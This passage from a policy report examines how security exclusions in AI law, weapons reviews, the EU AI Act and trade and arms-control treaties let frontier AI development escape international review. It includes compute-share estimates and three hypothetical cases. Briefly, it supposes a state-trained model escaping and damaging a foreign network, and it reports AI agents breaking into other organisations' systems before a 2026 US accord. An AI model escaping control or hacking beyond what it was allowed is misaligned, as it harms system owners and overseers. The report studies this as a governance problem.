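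In 2018 the UN's Human Rights Committee, a group of experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, stated that countries should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life. The committee can question governments about this in public when it reviews their reports, but its conclusions are not binding. China has never ratified the covenant. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it doesn't apply to US actions abroad.

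### How far these rules reach a frontier model

Rules on weapons and data mostly govern what a state does to other people, while rules on developing a frontier model have to address what the model could do, including things nobody intends.

| Regime | Training | Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | No | Only their use in war | Only resulting harm in war |
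| Weapons reviews | If the model is part of a weapon or method of warfare | If their use would be unlawful | If nobody could limit the weapon's effects |
| Planned autonomous weapons instrument | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, for attacks |
| REAIM texts | Voluntary testing and risk assessment | Mainly misuse by others | Voluntary human control |
| Political declaration | Voluntary testing and documentation | Only within defined uses | Voluntary shutdown of deployed systems |
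| General Assembly resolutions | Existing law applies | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Human rights bodies | Use of personal data; weapons development | Only through effects on rights | Only through effects on rights |

The case for the exclusions is good where the AI is plainly a weapon. The law of armed conflict is older and better established than any AI statute, it binds every state, and breaking it can lead to prison. An Article 36 review of an armed drone considers whom the drone might kill, which a civilian product assessment was not designed to do. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want weapons they can control, since an unreliable one endangers the soldiers next to it. If the exclusions covered only weapons, the law of armed conflict would justify much of what they exempt.

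The military and national security exclusions cover far more than weapons. None of the binding regimes covered here expressly requires a defence laboratory to assess a general-purpose model for systemic risks or report serious incidents, as the EU AI Act requires of large commercial developers. A careful state would run such tests on a weapon anyway, because it cannot judge whether the weapon is lawful without knowing how it behaves. But that assessment gives other governments no way to find out whether the state was careful, and it does not cover models that write code or analyse reports.

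### What reaches the three cases

In Case A, the law of armed conflict applies to what the armed forces do with the company's public model in a war, not to the company's training of it. If the ministry builds the model into a weapon and the state is bound by Article 36, the state must review that weapon. If a European intelligence service uses the model to read messages, people could complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

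Case B fits these regimes best. If the defence-only version guides weapons, the legal review should begin while the extra training is under way, and a state that has endorsed the political declaration should document that training for its own auditors. But 98 per cent of the training took place earlier, for a commercial product. The reviewers may not know what data the company used or which behaviours it tried to remove, unless the contract gives them that information. If the version only drafts plans for officers, the state could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to review the system.

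Case C falls mostly outside these rules. No binding regime described here requires a state to tell anyone that it is training a frontier model, or to test what the model can do. Later use in a weapon would require a review, but the same state would conduct it. If the model escaped in peacetime and damaged a foreign network, the affected country could demand compensation under the general law of state responsibility. It would first have to prove whose model it was, and most international courts could hear the claim only if the state that trained the model had accepted their jurisdiction.

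## How much frontier AI development could escape review

The security exclusions probably remove only a small share of current frontier AI development from international review. The low and middle estimates below range from 0.2 to 11 per cent, measured by computing power. If the US government took over or classified American developers' work, the share could exceed 80 per cent.

These estimates count only work for military, defence or national security purposes. Other frontier work escapes review because it never reaches a market, or because no agreement gives anyone abroad the right to examine it. The EU's AI Office is currently the only international body that can require a developer to submit a frontier model for examination.

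### A method for counting

A count takes three steps:

1. List each developer's frontier work by stage: training, testing, internal use, release and adaptation.
2. Note which instrument reaches each stage, and whether it lets anyone abroad examine the work.
3. Record why the rest escapes. The usual reasons are a security exclusion, a stage before the market, a state that has not joined, and a text that is only voluntary.

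Applied to the EU AI Act's rules, the method gives this result:

| Stage | When the Act reaches it | Why other work escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer later sells the model in the EU | No EU sale; a state trains the model for itself |
| Testing | The developer later sells the model in the EU | The research exclusion, if no sale follows |
| Internal use | Arguably, when the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU | Purely internal use; use outside the EU |
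| Release | The developer supplies the model in the EU | No EU sale; possibly a sale only to a member state's security service |
| Adaptation | The original developer does it, or someone else uses more than a third of the original compute | Small changes by a ministry or contractor; finished systems solely for defence |

Security purposes appear in only two of the five rows. Work often escapes review for several reasons at once, so one way to isolate an exclusion's effect is to ask whether any reviewer would gain access if it were deleted. Without Article 2(3), the EU AI Act would cover a contractor that sells a targeting system to the German army. It would still not cover an American laboratory that trains a model for the Pentagon, because nobody supplies that model in the EU.

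### The three cases against all the instruments

The last two rows of this table are American arrangements from 2026, described later in this section.

| Instrument | Case A: public model, also sold to a ministry | Case B: defence-only version | Case C: a state's own model | Examination from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systems | Civilian products | No | Civilian use in the EU | Yes, supranational |
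| EU AI Act, rules on models | Yes | Only if the original company does the extra training, and disputed even then | Normally no | Yes, supranational |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, but duties vary by country | No | Civilian use | Reports to other parties, once in force |
| US federal guidance | Agencies' use | Agencies' use | Agencies' use; little on training | No |
| Summit texts and companies' Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Voluntary, if a signatory does the training | General responsibility only | No |
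| UN panel and dialogue | Non-military uses | No | Non-military uses | Discussion of published research |
| US–China incident channel | If a government chooses | If a government chooses | If a government chooses | Notice only |
| Legal reviews of weapons | If part of a weapon | If part of a weapon | If part of a weapon | No |
| REAIM texts and political declaration | Military use, voluntary | Voluntary | Military work, voluntary | No |
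| European Court of Human Rights | Effects on people | Effects on people | Effects on people | Yes, mostly after harm |
| US order of June 2026 | Before public release, voluntary | Unclear | No public release to review | No |
| US accord of September 2026 | If the company signed | If the company signed | Only a contractor that signed | No |

Of these bodies, only the AI Office and the European Court of Human Rights can act today against an uncooperative developer or government. The Court examines laws and safeguards but does not test models. Whether a frontier model is examined before it does harm therefore depends on the AI Office and on whether the model is for sale in Europe.

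### The arithmetic of the three cases

The simplest measure divides the training compute that escapes by all the training compute. With Cases A and B alone, and all figures in units of 10^26 operations, the sum is:

0.06 ÷ (3 + 0.06) = 0.06 ÷ 3.06 ≈ 2 per cent

Even this 2 per cent depends on a ministry or an independent contractor doing the extra training. If the original company does it, the share may fall to zero.

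Adding Case C changes the result completely:

(0.06 + 5) ÷ (3 + 0.06 + 5) = 5.06 ÷ 8.06 ≈ 63 per cent

If a company had trained the Case C model for the public and the state had bought a copy, the escaping share would be 0.06 of 8.06, or 0.7 per cent, even though the state could use the model for the same intelligence work. The share therefore depends on who trains the model, because the AI Office can ask about most of the training when a government buys a commercial model but about none of it when the government trains its own.

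Security exclusions do not account for all of the 63 per cent, because the model in Case C would escape the EU's model rules even without those exclusions.

#### What compute leaves out

Training compute is easy for developers to count, but it understates the importance of adaptation. The small amount of extra training in Case B could be enough to train the model on classified data or adapt it for a weapon. These changes may matter more for safety than the other 98 per cent of training compute, and the company's tests of the public version would not cover them.

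The figures barely reflect the use of models, since an army that runs a bought model to rank targets adds nothing to the training total. Counting models gives a very different result, with one of the two models in Cases A and B escaping review, or two of the three if Case C is included. Neither way of counting is correct on its own. Compute shows how much development escapes review, while the number of models better indicates how many separate systems no outsider has checked.

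### Who owns the computers

Companies own most of the machines that could train a frontier model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the total performance in its dataset rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share belonging to governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The real shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

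More recent figures support this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Around 15 per cent of the chipmaker Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US support to serve their own national interests. But Epoch AI reports that companies appear to own most of that equipment too, so the 15 per cent does not measure how much states control.

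The US government is buying larger machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two of them. Equinox, due in 2026 at Argonne National Laboratory, will have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Solstice will have 100,000, more than any other AI machine at the department's laboratories.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) measures computing capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, an older chip, based on rated speed. One GB200 Blackwell chip equals 2.53 H100s. If the department's machines use similar chips, Solstice will equal about 253,000 H100s and Equinox about 25,000. By comparison, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

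If both machines ran at 30 per cent of their rated speed, a rough assumption, Solstice could train the model in Case C in about 39 days and Equinox in a little over a year. An American government laboratory will therefore soon own enough hardware for Case C, whether or not anyone there plans such a run. The computers OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have trained the same model in under six days, so a state able to train it would not necessarily match the frontier.

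Who owns a machine is also a poor guide to who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity from other companies, and a government can do the same. In November 2025 Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers. It will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across the company's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, the last of which handles sensitive but mostly unclassified work. By comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Agencies will be able to train and customise models on Amazon's new capacity as well as run them, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025). Building starts in 2026, so most of this capacity does not exist yet.

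### Defence sales and government-only models

Judging by public figures, frontier developers earn little of their income from defence contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though the amounts paid may be much lower. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, so even the full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been about 4 per cent of it. For OpenAI, $200 million is roughly 1 per cent of the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

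Sums of this size could pay for adapting a model but not for building a new frontier one. They also suggest that developers will keep building mainly for the public, so the AI Office can oversee the original training for as long as they sell in Europe. But the revenue share is a poor measure of how important the military work is. The Pentagon fought Anthropic in two courts over contract terms for a product that earned the company at most a few per cent of its income.

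Versions like the one in Case B already exist. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a line of models for US national security customers, and said they refuse less often when handling classified material. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, lists frontier reasoning models "tuned" for the department and for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear weapons. The department builds its AI agents on the best reasoning models from American companies. Neither Anthropic nor the department has published how much extra training its versions took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2 per cent in Case B is typical.

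### The Genesis Mission

The largest known state programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train "scientific foundation models" and create AI agents that test hypotheses.

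Much of the Genesis Mission work at Los Alamos and Sandia, two nuclear weapons laboratories, is civilian. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reports that the laboratories will lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. An exclusion based on who does the work could remove all 13 projects from review, while one limited to work done exclusively for security purposes would remove few of them.

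The programme also has a military side. Its order lists national security among the aims and applies classification rules to the platform. A week after the announcement, the NNSA asked industry for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security", according to the American Institute of Physics. The request does not necessarily mean that the agency has begun training any models.

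On present evidence, Genesis combines all three test cases and leans towards adaptation:

- The tuned versions of commercial models resemble Case B, at least where they serve only the nuclear weapons programme.
- The specialised models for chemistry or materials are new training by a state, as in Case C, but many will be too narrow to count as general-purpose.
- The department also wants to give some models away. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

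The first open model is Genesis-Science-1, which the department is developing with the company Arcee AI. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises a technical report along with the parameters, so foreign researchers will be able to test the model themselves. No instrument in the table above would have allowed them to demand this. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act would apply, because a government laboratory could deny that offering a free download is a commercial activity.

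Private companies supply a good part of the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. More than a dozen federal agencies now take part. A state programme that runs on donated commercial tools is hard to classify as "company" or "government", so anyone counting AI development by developer has to divide it project by project.

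The programme includes no foreign reviewers. The energy secretary reports to the President once a year through two White House offices. Under the order, officials should also seek opportunities for international scientific collaboration, but working on a fusion project, for example, would not give a foreign partner the right to inspect a weapons laboratory's models.

### What is public about China

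Human Progress reports that China had about 15 per cent of the performance in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and the United States about 75 per cent. In Epoch AI's chip data, the "China" category covers purchases by companies based there and does not indicate state ownership. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately, and the chip figures exclude computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. None of these figures measures how much capacity the Chinese state or army uses.

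Military adaptation is easier to find than military training. Researchers made ChatBIT, the army model, by adapting an older open-weight model from Meta. In this instance of Case B, Meta had no contract, no say in the adaptation and no way of knowing about it. The AI Office could question Meta about the original model in such a case, but neither could find out much about the military one.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in China and exempt developers that offer no such service. A Case C model could therefore stay outside civilian review there for the same reason as in Europe. The lack of evidence does not show that China has no state training programme, or that it has a large one.

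### The review that American frontier models get now

#### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It creates a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Developers take part voluntarily. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the order does not make government approval mandatory.

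The NSA runs the classified benchmarks that measure a model's ability to attack computer systems. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the agency's director also decides, after consulting other officials, which models the government may include in the reviews. The NSA has the skills to do this testing and can compare a model with attack techniques that no civilian tester knows about. It is also a likely customer for models that are good at breaking into networks.

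The order adds to an older programme at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Biden administration began this testing to mirror the safety institutes of other governments (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

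Outsiders cannot see how the new reviews work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026) asked the President to publish the framework, which the government had kept confidential for the three months since the order.

In both programmes, American officials examine American companies' models, and other governments have no right to the results. Both also depend on a public release, so a model that a company delivers only to the Pentagon might never be examined under either.

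Other governments can examine some frontier models when developers invite them to. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK has no frontier developer of its own, yet its AI Security Institute runs capability tests on such models. This testing is closer to foreign review than anything in the June order, but developers can withdraw access, and no agreement between states requires the testing.

#### The September 2026 accord

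On 29 September, after several companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump signed an accord with six technology companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies will work with "independent auditors", who assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. They will also try to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

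The accord has no legal force. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is described as "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

Auditors could learn more about a model's training than the AI Office does, since they work inside the company and don't have to wait until the model is sold in Europe. That would help with the internal models that largely escape the EU Act. Auditors would need security clearance, and probably the customer's consent, to examine defence versions. They would presumably report to the company, and the accord is a domestic agreement between companies and a president. Other states will benefit only from what the auditors or the companies decide to publish.

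### Low, middle and high estimates

The three test cases contain only two large training runs, so a single state model greatly changes the result. Real developers do far more computing than the test cases include. On the same rough assumption as before, OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 could perform about 3.3×10^28 operations in a year, enough to train the Case C model 65 times, although much of that capacity serves customers. A real-world estimate should therefore compare total computing capacity.

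At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s and Anthropic had roughly 1.2 million, for a total of about 2.94 million. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, and Anthropic's probably grew faster. If the combined total grew fourfold again, it would reach about 11.8 million at the end of 2026.

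The estimates for governments use the Energy Department's two machines and Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon's addition is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, based on Epoch AI's conversion rate of about 945 H100 equivalents per megawatt for Nvidia's 2025 chips.

| Estimate | Assumption | Capacity for excluded work (H100 equivalents) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Equinox does nothing but excluded frontier work | 25,000 | 0.2% |
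| Middle, lower end | Solstice does the same | 278,000 | 2% |
| Middle, upper end | So does all of Amazon's new government capacity | 1.5 million | 11% |
| High | The US government takes over or classifies American frontier development | Nearly all American capacity | 83% |

The low and middle figures tend to be too high. They leave out Google, Meta, SpaceX and every Chinese developer, so the total is too small. They also count each machine's whole capacity as excluded work, although Argonne is mainly a civilian laboratory and agencies will use much of Amazon's capacity for ordinary computing. In addition, Solstice and Amazon's data centres may not be complete until the companies have grown further.

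The figures could also understate the share because they omit secret machines, capacity that agencies rent elsewhere and programmes outside the United States. The errors that overstate it look larger, so a true share of 1 to 4 per cent seems more likely than 11 per cent. This judgement rests on incomplete data, and a single undisclosed project could overturn it.

More frontier work probably escapes review through the research exclusion. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training, and every developer trains some models that never reach customers. If a tenth of the two companies' capacity went into such models and experiments, that share would equal all of Amazon's planned government capacity. The tenth is illustrative because no developer publishes the actual share.

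The high estimate is instead based on national shares of AI supercomputer performance. In Epoch AI's dataset, the United States has about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent. If frontier development takes place only in these two countries and follows those shares, a complete takeover by the US government would remove about 83 per cent of it from review (75/90). If the Chinese government also took over development there, almost nothing would be left to review. The share escaping review would be lower if the government that took over let companies keep selling versions of its models in Europe, because the AI Office could then ask how those versions were developed.

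### Proposals for a government takeover

In its 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited competition with China in recommending a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that start-ups cannot protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, that decisions about technology of such military importance belong in an accountable chain of command, and that a single national project could slow down for safety reasons without losing to a domestic competitor.

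Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that such a project would be dangerous because other states would notice its huge data centres, and a rival that feared permanent inferiority might sabotage them. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, worry more about domestic power, and expect centralisation to put too much of it in too few hands. They are unsure that centralisation would improve security or ease the race with China.

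The argument about rivals seems the most serious for review. A classified project would give other states the strongest reason to want inspection when the law gave them the least access. An advantage of such projects is that two governments could negotiate over two of them more easily than over a dozen companies, as they did over nuclear arsenals. But the projects would be secret from the start, even if the governments never negotiated.

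American policy currently points away from a government takeover. In an assessment of NSPM-11 written with Horowitz, Nguyen says the government is "unable to outbuild the frontier" and so uses contracts to shape its relations with the companies that can. Agencies are also contracting with several competing suppliers to avoid depending on any one. The Genesis order refers to the Manhattan Project, but it sets up partnerships and gives the Energy Department no power to take over a company's models.

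A government could shield some frontier AI development from review without owning the developer or its models. Suppose the NSA examined a model before release, found it unusually good at breaking into networks, and persuaded the developer to supply it only to security agencies. The company would still own the model and employ the people who made it. But as long as the model never reached the EU market, the AI Office would probably have no more access to it than to Case C. The June order does not give the government power to impose this arrangement, but a company with large federal contracts might find the request hard to refuse.

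### What public records cannot show

The estimates rest on announcements and on analysts' models of chip sales, and the least certain inputs are the ones that matter most for security work. Public records do not show:

- how much compute any government has used to train or adapt a model on a classified network
- how far government-only versions differ from the public ones, including which refusals their makers removed
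- what frontier developers have actually earned from defence and intelligence customers
- which models the NSA has examined under the June order, and what it found
- whether China's army or intelligence services train large models of their own.

Governments could publish some information about their security agencies' AI development without much risk. For example, they could report the total compute these agencies use for training, rounded to the nearest power of ten, without revealing anything about what the models do. None of the instruments in this section's table requires or recommends disclosing that number.

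Physical evidence helps only a little in estimating how much development could escape review. Epoch AI maps many of the world's large AI data centres, but those data centres hold less than half of the estimated computing capacity. A gigawatt data centre is difficult to conceal, but its power use looks much the same whether it is training a model for a defence ministry or running a public chatbot.

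## How exclusions are stretched and how other treaties limit them

How much AI work an exclusion removes from review depends on both its wording and how governments use it. A government can stretch an exclusion by changing a project's stated purpose, hiring a contractor to do the work, classifying the project, or moving police and border tools under national security.

| Method | Invented example | Signs that outsiders can see |
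|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a purpose | A ministry renames a welfare-fraud model a tool against hostile financing | The supplier, staff and data stay the same, but the description changes soon after a new law or an awkward question |
| Using contractors | An agency buys a model's results instead of the model | Payments for "analysis" match no entry in any AI register, and the agency and the company refer questions to each other |
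| Classifying open work | A laboratory moves a model's training to a secret network | Papers, tenders and test results stop, but the funding continues |
| Moving police or border tools | An interior ministry transfers face recognition to its security service | Evidence from the system still appears in ordinary criminal trials |

None of these signs proves abuse. For example, a laboratory may classify a model because it has started training it on weapons data. The AI exclusions are also too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from older security exemptions in defence purchasing and surveillance.

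### The security exemption in EU defence purchasing

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states depart from EU rules to protect their essential security interests in the production and trade of arms. Governments have often relied on it to buy military equipment without inviting bids from the rest of the EU. *Transparency in Defence Procurement Without Competition* says the EU adopted its 2009 directive on defence procurement partly to reduce the use of Article 346.

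The EU's defence procurement directive had little effect. *Towards the Reform of Directive 2009/81/EC on Defence Procurement* (Santopinto, 2026) reports that the share of defence contracts published in the EU's tender database was about 8.5 per cent in 2011–2015 and 11.71 per cent in 2016–2018. In June 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, estimated that governments still awarded around 80 per cent of defence procurement directly, without open competition. Santopinto thinks the true figure may be slightly lower. The European Commission has found that high-value, complex systems are especially likely to stay outside the directive.

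These percentages do not measure how often states used Article 346, because the directive has exemptions of its own, including one for purchases from other governments, and in many cases states did not apply the directive at all. Santopinto lists four reasons why they avoided it: favouring national arms companies, securing work for local suppliers, avoiding complicated procedures, and buying from the United States government. The first reason is partly about strategy and sovereignty, but none of the four is secrecy, the usual defence of a security exemption.

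Offsets are a clear case of relabelling. A government that demands an offset makes a foreign arms supplier compensate the buyer's economy, for instance by placing orders with local companies. According to a Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor, 18 member states had rules that systematically required offsets, and these rules were "clearly incompatible" with the EU treaties. All 18 have since abolished or revised them, and any remaining rules require a case-by-case analysis of whether the conditions of Article 346 are met. Legal pressure removed the blanket rules, but it is harder to tell how carefully ministries carry out the analysis.

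Enforcement was weak even though the Commission could take governments to court and rival companies had a financial reason to complain. The Commission opened only a few cases and completed none, and companies seldom sued, presumably because they hoped to win future contracts from the same ministries. AI exclusions are likely to face even fewer challenges, because no competitor loses money when an intelligence agency skips a risk assessment.

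### The Pegasus inquiry

NSO Group's phone spyware Pegasus is the best-documented example of a security tool that governments used for other purposes. In July 2021, journalists and researchers published an investigation based on a list of around 50,000 phone numbers of possible targets. The European Parliament opened an inquiry in March 2022.

The European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023) found that NSO Group had sold its products to 22 end-users in at least 14 member states. It also found illegitimate use of spyware in at least four: Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain. Some governments that had deployed spyware invoked the national security exemption both to justify the surveillance and to refuse to comment on it.

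The European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission following the investigation*, adopted in June 2023 by 411 votes to 97 with 37 abstentions, regretted that national governments, the Council and the Commission had not fully cooperated. In Spain, it was unclear who had authorised the spyware in 47 cases. The Commission had treated possible breaches as a matter for national authorities, but the inquiry's report stated that national security is not an "unlimited carve out" from EU law, and that a state invoking it must show that its security would be compromised. This position is close to the EU Court's rulings.

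By October 2026 the Commission had still not proposed the legislation that the Parliament wanted, according to *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). At least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament are known to have been targets of spyware, and a draft of the inquiry's report mentioned "some sixty detected infections" within the Commission. In July 2026, Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* revealed that someone had repeatedly hacked Stelios Kouloglou with Pegasus while he was a member of the inquiry. The attackers could have read the committee's confidential documents. Nobody has attributed the attack to a particular government (The Hacker News, 2026).

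Researchers could investigate the Pegasus spyware because it leaves traces on victims' phones. A model that ranks people for a watch list leaves no such traces, so the public would probably learn of its abuse only through a leak or an official auditor.

The Parliament's recommendation on audits would therefore be even more useful for AI than for spyware. It wanted an independent body with security clearance to be able to audit every state purchase of spyware. An auditor with the same powers over AI could compare what an agency said it was buying with how it used the product, without publishing either.

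#### Police and border forces

Police and border forces have less need to stretch the national security exclusion if ordinary law already gives them enough freedom. *Automating Authority*, a report on security AI by the campaign group Statewatch, lists several ways the EU AI Act gives them such freedom. The Act allows secrecy over the testing and use of police and border AI, and it exempts the EU's large policing and migration databases until 2030.

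Statewatch quotes a document crediting an informal group of senior police officers with "important changes in the Council position" on the EU AI Act, including exceptions for law enforcement. A count of national security claims would miss these concessions, and tightening the national security exclusion would not affect them. Tightening the police rules might shift the use of some tools to the security services.

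### Whether cost limits evasion

In a Verfassungsblog essay, Vogiatzoglou suspects that separate security-only products are unprofitable. If so, evasion should be limited. He adds that security agencies may lack the money and skills to develop AI without industry, and that useful AI typically begins with commercial providers. EU-funded security research must also comply with EU law.

This argument is strongest for a new frontier model, which few companies could afford to train for security agencies alone. It is weaker for an adapted model like the one in Case B, because a ministry can pay for the extra training without paying for the original model. NSO Group's 22 end-users in the EU suggest that a product sold only to governments can have many buyers. Vogiatzoglou gives no cost figures, so it is hard to say at what point the argument stops applying.

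### Wording that makes stretching harder

An exclusion can require a government to try milder measures first. The part of the EU's rules on purchasing by utilities titled *Scope, Definitions and General Principles* exempts a security contract only to the extent that "less intrusive measures", such as requiring bidders to keep information confidential, cannot protect the state's essential security interests. If an AI law used similar wording, an agency would have to explain why a secret register or an inspector with security clearance was not enough.

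#### Self-judging clauses in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the most closely studied security exception. Article XXI(b) of its agreement on trade in goods allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Governments disagreed about whether the words "it considers" let a member decide for itself only whether an action is necessary, or also whether an emergency exists.

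A WTO panel addressed this in its 2019 report on *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security measures. The United States, a third party in the case, called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that a panel could not rule on it.

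The panel rejected both arguments and divided the decision between itself and the state:

1. The panel decides whether one of the listed situations exists. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
2. The state defines its essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot relabel ordinary trade interests. The less the emergency resembles war, the more precisely the state must explain them.
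3. The panel checks whether the measure could plausibly protect those interests.
4. If it could, the state alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

The panel ruled for Russia, finding its explanation "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict with Ukraine was obvious and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. The test is therefore easy to pass in a real crisis, but it would be harder for a government that called a welfare-fraud model a security tool.

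The United States has never accepted this kind of review. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States had justified on security grounds. The US trade representative's office said that it would not remove the tariffs and that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" such decisions (USTR 2022). The United States then appealed, but the WTO's appeals body could not hear the case because members had not agreed on new judges, which left the disputes on hold indefinitely (law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*).

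The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposes to end review altogether. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed situations existed, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. The paper argues that litigation is "futile" because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks essential to its security. American conduct since 2022 supports that prediction, though a government that keeps its tariffs after losing a case still harms its reputation.

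IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) describes a "rebalancing" approach that the Biden administration suggested in December 2024. A country harmed by a security measure could seek compensating trade concessions without any ruling on whether the measure was justified. The post leaves open whether the Trump administration still supports this, since its 2026 paper does not mention it. An AI agreement could copy the idea by letting members restrict chip exports to a state that kept a large programme outside review.

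Trade disputes are a poor guide to AI because trade measures are visible. Ukraine knew that Russia was stopping its goods, but a country may not know that another is training a model. A different part of the trade exception, Article XXI(a), would also do more damage in an AI agreement. It lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests, and it does not limit that choice to listed situations. AI review consists mostly of obtaining information, so a similar clause could defeat it entirely.

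#### Managed access to chemical weapons sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has no general military exclusion. It bans chemical weapons for everyone and permits toxic chemicals only for certain purposes, including some military ones such as testing protective equipment. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, including a military base. The convention's Article IX and Verification Annex set out the procedure:

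1. The member sends a request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), naming the site and the suspected violation.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority of all its members. The host cannot veto it.
3. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. Inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site and negotiate with the host over which areas they will see.
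5. The host must let them inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
6. Inside, the host can protect secrets through "managed access". It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to substances relevant to the convention. It can also let inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of visiting them all.
7. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. It may not use managed access to hide a violation.

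The procedure's deterrent effect is hard to measure, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspections achieved more. By July 2023, OPCW inspectors at military depots and destruction plants had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. They had less success with undeclared weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the next year a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

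Managed access would need major changes to work for AI. Logging off computers protects secrets at a chemical plant, but in an AI laboratory the computers are what inspectors need to examine. Inspectors at the gate can stop a lorry, but they cannot see someone copying a model to another site over a network. Inspectors can also test a chemical sample for one agreed thing, such as a banned substance, without learning anything else. Governments have no comparable list of banned model properties, and no test that reliably detects such properties.

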